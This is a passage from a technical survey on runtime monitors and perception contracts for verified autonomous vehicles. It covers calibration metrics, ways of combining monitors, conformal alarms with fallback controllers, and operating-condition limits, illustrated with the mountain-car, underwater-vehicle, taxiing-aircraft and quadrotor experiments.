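A logical formula joins the assumptions. "A₁ and A₂" means the proof needs both, such as a start state in the verified range and an accurate motion model. "A₁ or A₂" suits redundant sensors, where one working sensor is enough.

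Engineers can find the assumptions by dividing the possible start states and model parameters into small boxes and running the verification program on each. The assumption is then that the start state and parameters lie in one of the boxes where the proof succeeded. A vehicle outside these boxes may still be safe, because a proof can fail when the computed sets become too wide or the program runs out of time, as well as when the vehicle could get into danger.

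### Calibrated confidence

Each assumption A gets its own monitor, which outputs a confidence m between 0 and 1 as an estimate of the probability that A holds. Ruchkin and colleagues measure the quality of this estimate in two main ways. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the confidence and the actual frequency:

ECE = E[ |P(A | m) − m| ]

The conservative calibration error counts only overconfidence, and takes the worst case:

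CCE = max over p of [p − P(A | m = p)]

Suppose a monitor outputs 0.9 half of the time and 0.3 the other half. The assumption holds in 80% of the cases where it outputs 0.9 and 50% of the cases where it outputs 0.3. The errors are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is their average, 0.15. The CCE is 0.1, because the monitor is overconfident only when it outputs 0.9. A CCE of zero or less means that the monitor never overstates the probability.

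Raw confidences are often badly calibrated, so the researchers correct them with Platt scaling, which stretches and shifts the log-odds:

ln(m′/(1 − m′)) = a · ln(m/(1 − m)) + b

They choose a and b using recordings in which they know whether the assumption held. A weight λ sets how heavily overconfidence counts in this choice. At λ = 0.5, overconfidence and underconfidence count equally, and at λ = 0.8, overconfidence counts four times as much.

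A monitor can be well calibrated and still be uninformative. If an assumption holds in 70% of runs, a monitor that always outputs 0.7 has no calibration error, but it cannot tell a good run from a bad one. The two cars that report an offset of 0.95, one at 0.8 metres and the other at 1.3, must receive the same confidence. If one in 100 such runs has the larger error, a calibrated monitor outputs 0.99 for both cars. That number comes only from how often the fault occurred in the recordings.

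### Combining the monitors

If the proof needs both assumptions, the simplest way to combine the two monitors' confidences is to take their product, m₁m₂, which is correct when the assumptions are independent and the monitors perfectly calibrated. With confidences of 0.95 and 0.1, the product is 0.095. An equally weighted average would give 0.525, although one of the two necessary conditions has probably failed. Ruchkin and colleagues also tried the square of the product, which is more cautious, as well as logistic regression and a Bayesian estimate updated at every step, both of which learn from joint recordings of the two monitors. The product needs no joint recordings, so separate teams can develop the monitors.

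The paper proves limits on the product's error. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the largest calibration errors of the two monitors at any confidence level. Unless these are very large, the product's ECE is at most

√(Var(m₁) · Var(m₂)) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₁ε₂

If both confidences have a standard deviation of 0.2 and both errors are 0.05, the limit is about 14 percentage points. The guarantee against overconfidence is weaker. When the product of the confidences is x, the theorem guarantees only that both assumptions hold with probability at least (x − ε₁)(x − ε₂), provided neither factor is negative. Even with perfect monitors, a product of 0.9 guarantees a probability of at least 0.81, and a product of 0.5 guarantees at least 0.25.

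These results depend on the two assumptions being independent given the combined confidence. Ruchkin and colleagues report that this independence held approximately in their experiments and that relying on it is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. That exception applies to redundant sensors, because a shared cause such as fog makes joint failure more likely than independence implies.

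For an "and" formula, however, a shared cause of failure makes the product of the assumptions' probabilities too low. If two assumptions each hold 90% of the time and always fail together, the probability that both hold is 90%, but the product is 81%. The product is too high when the assumptions tend to fail at different times. If two assumptions each hold half of the time but never at the same time, the product is 25%, but the true probability is zero.

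The two monitors in these experiments can also be wrong at the same time, because they share the same inputs and one misleading sequence of measurements can raise both confidences. If both wrongly output 0.95, the product of their confidences is still about 0.90.

### From the assumptions to safety

Two further theorems connect the combined confidence m with the probability that the vehicle stays safe. They start from the fact that a run in which all the assumptions hold is safe, because engineers have proved it. Writing A for the whole formula, this gives

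P(safe | m) = P(A | m) + P(safe and not A | m).

The last term cannot be negative, so the probability of safety is at least the probability that the assumptions hold. Therefore, if m overstates the probability of the assumptions by at most ε, it overstates the probability of safety by at most ε, which is the theorem for the conservative calibration error.

The theorem for the expected calibration error needs more, because a vehicle can be safe even though an assumption has failed. It has the form

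ECE for safety ≤ r₁ + r₂ + ECE for the assumptions,

where r₁ limits the probability that a run is safe when the model cannot represent it, and r₂ limits the probability that a run is safe when the model can represent it but the assumptions fail. If broken assumptions rarely matter, r₂ is large and the confidence says little about danger.

In the experiments, the mountain car still succeeded in 18% of the cases where the assumptions were broken, and an underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6%. If a monitor raised an alarm every time an assumption failed, its alarms in those cases would be unnecessary, even if it detected every failure correctly.

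### Inferring an error law in the mountain car

The mountain car counts as safe if it reaches the top of a hill within 110 steps. Its sensors measure a position of p + cv and a velocity of v + dp, where p and v are the true values. The constants c and d are unknown but fixed throughout a run, with c between −1 and 1 and d between −0.01 and 0.02. The contract is state-dependent because the position error grows with speed and the velocity error depends on position.

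A monitor can infer these constants without observing an error directly. Suppose the first measurements are a position of −0.5 and a velocity of −0.005. The car starts at rest, so the position error cv is zero and the true position is −0.5. The measured velocity is entirely error, so −0.005 = d × (−0.5), which gives d = 0.01.

Some steps later, the motion model and the known engine commands place the car at −0.6 with a velocity of −0.02, but the sensor reports −0.61. The error of −0.01 equals c × (−0.02), so c = 0.5. The monitor can now predict the position error in any state. It is zero when the car is at rest and 0.02 at a velocity of 0.04.

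Real runs include small random disturbances, so no values fit the measurements exactly. The monitor draws many triples of start position, c and d, predicts the measurements for each, and gives more weight to triples whose predictions are closer to the actual measurements. The confidence in the first assumption is the share of the total weight on triples for which the proof succeeded.

This inference works because engineers already know the form of the error and the car's initial speed. The car's motion on the hill also gives evidence about its position. Suppose a car is at −0.4 but its reported position is −0.5 because of a constant shift, which the model does not include. The pull of gravity is about five times as strong at −0.4 as at −0.5, so the car's motion would soon fail to match the reported position. In the lane example, the same steering moves the car sideways by the same amount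 at every offset, so the car's motion would not reveal a constant shift.

The second assumption is that the car follows the motion model for the less steep of two possible hills, with c and d in their stated ranges. The program ModelGuard tests this by searching for model parameters consistent with the latest six observations. The first monitor does not sample the steepness, so a steeper hill can also distort that monitor's estimates of c and d.

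### How well the combined confidence predicts safety

Ruchkin and colleagues recorded 2,002 mountain-car runs. They tuned the monitors on a random half, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. Their measure of how well a monitor separates safe from unsafe cases is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen safe case receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

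Their other experiment used a detailed simulator of an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline. The vehicle approached the pipe from 12 to 22 metres away and had to turn sharply before coming within 10 metres. In a third of the runs, on average, a fin got stuck and limited the turn. To approximate a delay, the researchers made the heading sensor's error roughly proportional to the commanded turn. The first monitor estimated whether the current distance and heading were in the verified range, and the second ran ModelGuard on the latest four observations. A moment counted as safe if the vehicle stayed between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds.

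The results for predicting safety, with equal weight on both kinds of calibration error, were:

| Monitor | Mountain car: AUC | Mountain car: ECE | Underwater vehicle: AUC | Underwater vehicle: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.699 | 0.285 | 0.796 | 0.111 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.674 | 0.241 | 0.659 | 0.239 |
| Product | 0.784 | 0.129 | 0.821 | 0.107 |
| Squared product | 0.784 | 0.213 | 0.821 | 0.239 |
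| Weighted average | 0.742 | 0.223 | 0.807 | 0.188 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.129 | 0.829 | 0.079 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.760 | 0.328 | 0.917 | 0.140 |

The first mountain-car monitor was very good at checking the first assumption, with an AUC of 0.987. It was much worse at predicting safety because the car could also fail on the steeper hill, a failure the second monitor was meant to detect. Multiplying the two monitors' outputs improved the safety predictions considerably, giving an AUC of 0.784, but the product still ranked about one in five pairs of safe and unsafe cases in the wrong order.

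For the underwater vehicle, the product was only slightly better than the first monitor alone. The Bayesian estimate did best there but was the worst calibrated for the mountain car. The 3,880 underwater samples came from 194 runs, so they provide much less evidence than 3,880 independent samples would.

Squaring the product cannot change the AUC, because it keeps the confidences in the same order. For the underwater vehicle, it reduced overconfidence, lowering the CCE from 0.184 to −0.044. Calibrating the individual monitors more cautiously, with λ = 0.8, lowered the CCE of the unsquared product for the same vehicle to −0.080. In the mountain car, the same calibration change barely reduced the CCE (from 0.180 to 0.176) and raised the ECE from 0.129 to 0.223. The second monitor had become more cautious on average but less cautious at confidences of 90% and above, where an error matters most.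 Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the confidence as an early warning rather than as the final judgement on safety.

### An alarm for breaches of the error bound

A monitor can also focus on the one assumption about perception, that the error stays within the bound used to design the controller. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) calibrates an alarm for violations of this assumption and connects it to a controller that always has a safe fallback.

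At every step, the controller plans a normal manoeuvre and a fallback that begin with the same command. The fallback uses only measurements that stay reliable when the neural network fails, such as wheel speed. It must end in a recovery region, a set of states in which the vehicle can remain safe without the network. For an aircraft on the ground, this could be standing still on the runway. If the alarm is raised by the time the perception error first exceeds its bound, the fallback is still available and the vehicle provably stays safe.

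The alarm uses an anomaly score, a number that tends to be high for unfamiliar images. To set the threshold, the researchers record runs in which they know the true state. In each run with a breach, they note the score at the first step where the error exceeds the bound. With 50 such runs and a tolerance δ of 10%, the alarm goes off whenever the current score reaches the sixth-lowest of the 50. If a new breach comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 51 scores, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is 6/51, or about 12%.

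In general, with n recorded breaches,

P(no alarm by the first breach | a breach occurs) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + D.

Here D is the total variation distance between the distributions of first breaches in calibration and in operation. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, and ranges from 0 to 1. The guarantee uses only one score per run, so errors within a run can be dependent. The vehicle can become unsafe only after a missed breach, so the same expression also bounds the probability of an unsafe run.

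The definition of a breach is used only during calibration, when the true state is available. Engineers could therefore replace the fixed bound with a state-dependent contract, and the alarm's guarantee would have the same form. They would still have to prove that the controller tolerates every error the contract allows.

The method needs about 20 recorded runs with a breach for a miss rate of 5%, and about 100 for 1%. With fewer, it can meet the target only by raising the alarm every time. Low scores at breaches also lower the threshold, so an uninformative anomaly score causes many false alarms even though the miss rate stays within its limit.

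### Taxiing and quadrotor tests

Sinha and colleagues tested the alarm on a simulated aircraft that taxied along a runway using a camera. They trained the perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and other weather that began during a run. In an earlier set of 20 runs without the alarm, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft left the runway every time.

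The controller's bound allowed an error of up to 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 metres in sideways position. The anomaly score came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, usually with larger errors if the image is unfamiliar. The researchers calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more from the same range of weather. The share of missed breaches stayed within the theoretical limit at every tolerance they tried. At tolerances down to 5%, the alarm almost never stopped the aircraft in a run without a breach.

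With the limit on missed breaches set to 10%, the aircraft stayed on the runway in every run shown. In over 80% of the runs that the alarm stopped, the aircraft would otherwise have left the runway. The other stops were not needed for safety, although in most of them the perception error had probably exceeded the bound.

The calibration runs used the same controller and mix of weather as the test runs, so D was zero, the most favourable case. A knock that tilts the camera could shift every estimate while the images remain sharp and familiar. The autoencoder might then reconstruct them well, and the alarm would not go off. If the calibration runs contained no such failures, D could be close to 1 and the guarantee would be vacuous. The vehicle cannot measure D in operation because it does not know the true errors.

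The quadrotor simulations tested only the fallback, because the researchers gave the controller a perfect alarm. In one, vision failed while the drone was landing. The controller had kept a safe way to abort, so the drone flew away, whereas a controller that planned only the landing crashed. In another, the drone had to cross a strip where landing was unsafe, such as a busy road. The controller kept a landing site on the near side within reach until the drone could reach one on the far side. The drone came down in the unsafe strip when a different version of the controller looked for a landing site only after the failure.

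An alarm is final in this system because the controller has no way to return to normal operation after a fault. The controller in *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) responds more gradually, by computing the uncertainty that comes from unfamiliar measurements and adapting its safety constraints to it. Its safety depends on whether the computed uncertainty covers the actual error.

### Conditions on the outputs alone

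Some assumptions refer only to quantities that the vehicle can observe, so a monitor can check them exactly. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that generates such assumptions automatically. The program uses models of the controller and the vehicle, allows the perception network to output anything, and finds the sequences of outputs that keep the vehicle safe.

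The program combines the controller, the motion model and the safety requirement into one system with a finite number of states. It marks a state as an error if the vehicle could fail from there regardless of the next output. It then hides everything except the outputs and merges the states that an observer of the outputs could not tell apart. If any state in a merged group is an error, the whole group counts as an error. The result is a small automaton that accepts only safe output sequences.

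This approach was applied to TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. In the simplest version, the position is left, centre or right, and the heading is left, straight or right. The aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight. An output of "left of centre, heading right" is wrong, but the controller responds by going straight, which is the correct command for the aircraft's true state. The monitor therefore accepts this output, even if the network repeats it indefinitely.

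If the network instead reports "left of centre, heading left", the controller turns right, and the aircraft moves into the right-hand zone, heading right. The monitor allows this report once, but a second identical report violates the condition because only a left turn is safe from this new state. Like the bounds that Astorga and colleagues derived from the controller's tolerance, this condition concerns the effect of an error, not its size.

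The monitor can work out the true state without receiving it, because in the model the start state is known, each output determines a command, and each command determines the next state. It therefore tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning, calculating its position from the commands alone. The automaton has seven states, one for each position and heading that the aircraft can reach and still recover from. With 101 position zones, it has 301 states, and the program took 82 seconds to generate it.

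On a real taxiway, wind and uneven braking would gradually make this calculation wrong. A more realistic model would allow several next states for each command, so the observer could tell fewer states apart and the condition would become stricter. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that the condition may even become impossible to satisfy, in which case no check of the outputs alone can guarantee safety.

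The researchers confirmed that their aircraft model, with the monitor included, never violates the safety requirement. Using error rates from 11,108 images, they also calculated how often the network would violate the generated condition. For two versions of the network with different accuracy, the probability of at least one violation approached 1 as the run got longer. If every violation stopped the aircraft, it would stop on almost every long run. The guarantee also requires the monitor to block a forbidden output before the controller acts on it, so the system needs another source of commands.

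A monitor can also check whether the network's internal activity looks normal. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) extracts rules about neuron values that indicate a likely mistake. Of the same 11,108 images, 82.1% pass the check. When an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row.

If successive images were independent, three would fail in a row only about 0.6% of the time. But glare or a dirty lens affects many images in a row, so long runs of failures are probably more common. The analysis also assumes the mix of images never changes. Passing the check makes an accurate output more likely but does not bound its error.

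### Environmental limits

An assumption can also specify the conditions in which the perception module works well enough. Li, Yang and colleagues obtained their aircraft-landing contract by narrowing the range of lighting until the safety proof succeeded. Their program starts with a wide range, fits a contract to the perception errors in that range and computes where the aircraft could go. If the aircraft could leave the safe region, the program divides the start states more finely, removes lighting conditions with large errors and tries again.

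Li and colleagues varied the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. After 12 rounds, the remaining range had an irregular shape. The program had removed many of the darkest and brightest conditions, but also a patch of nearly normal brightness in which glare from the sun hid the runway markings. At the same sun angles, landings in dimmer light remained acceptable. Separate limits on brightness and sun angle would therefore either include conditions with glare or exclude safe ones.

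In operation, the aircraft could calculate the sun's direction from the time and its approximate position, and measure brightness with a light sensor. Neither requires the precise state that the camera is supposed to provide. Engineers would still have to match the simulator's brightness settings to real light levels.

The landing tests support the limits as a guide to safety. All 30 simulated landings inside the limits met the safety requirement, while eight of ten outside them failed. In a second experiment, with fog and darkness, a racing drone completed all 20 runs inside its limits safely and failed in 19 of 20 outside them. Since some runs outside the limits succeeded, leaving them is a warning but does not prove danger. With no failures in 30 landings, the failure rate inside the limits could still be as high as about 10% at 95% confidence.

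Perception outputs can still violate the contract in favourable conditions. The 30 safe landings contained about 410 outputs outside the contract, and a lighting monitor would have reported no problem at any of those moments.

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to prove that an aircraft converges to its planned path. A Lyapunov function V measures how far the system is from its target, and the proof requires V to decrease everywhere outside a target region, for every output the contract allows.

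Suppose, in a simplified case, that an aircraft is x metres to one side of its path and moves back at a speed proportional to the estimated distance y. With V = x²/2, the rate of change of V is −kxy for some positive k, so V decreases as long as the estimate has the same sign as the true distance. At a distance of 4 metres, an estimate of 1 metre still makes V decrease, despite the error of 3 metres. Close to the path, even a small error can reverse the sign, so the proof needs a target region. In the landing system, this region corresponds to a position error of up to 3.6 metres when the aircraft's orientation is exactly right.

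The researchers searched for suitable conditions in simulator images with varying brightness and sun angle, and in Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports to which they added different levels of darkness and snow. In both sets, they found a range of conditions with a convergence proof. The proof assumes that every output satisfies the contract, but their method fits the contract to only a chosen share of the sampled outputs, so the guarantee does not cover the rest.

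### Assumptions that nobody listed

All of these methods monitor only the assumptions that engineers have written down. The theorems of Ruchkin and colleagues require these assumptions to be sufficient for safety. If the proof also depends on an unwritten assumption, the vehicle can be in danger even when every monitor is correct.

When Sun, Yang and Mitra delayed the camera images of a quadrotor landing on a pad, for example, the predicted regions missed the pad far more often. A monitor that checked only the light, the start position and the pad's visibility would have detected no problem. Once engineers know about the delay, they can add a limit on it to the monitored assumptions, which the drone can check by comparing its sensors' time stamps.

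A general consistency test such as ModelGuard can sometimes detect a cause that nobody anticipated. For example, it detects a delay if the measurements no longer fit the drone's movement. But while the drone hovers, old and new images show almost the same view, so the test may not detect the delay until the drone starts to move quickly.
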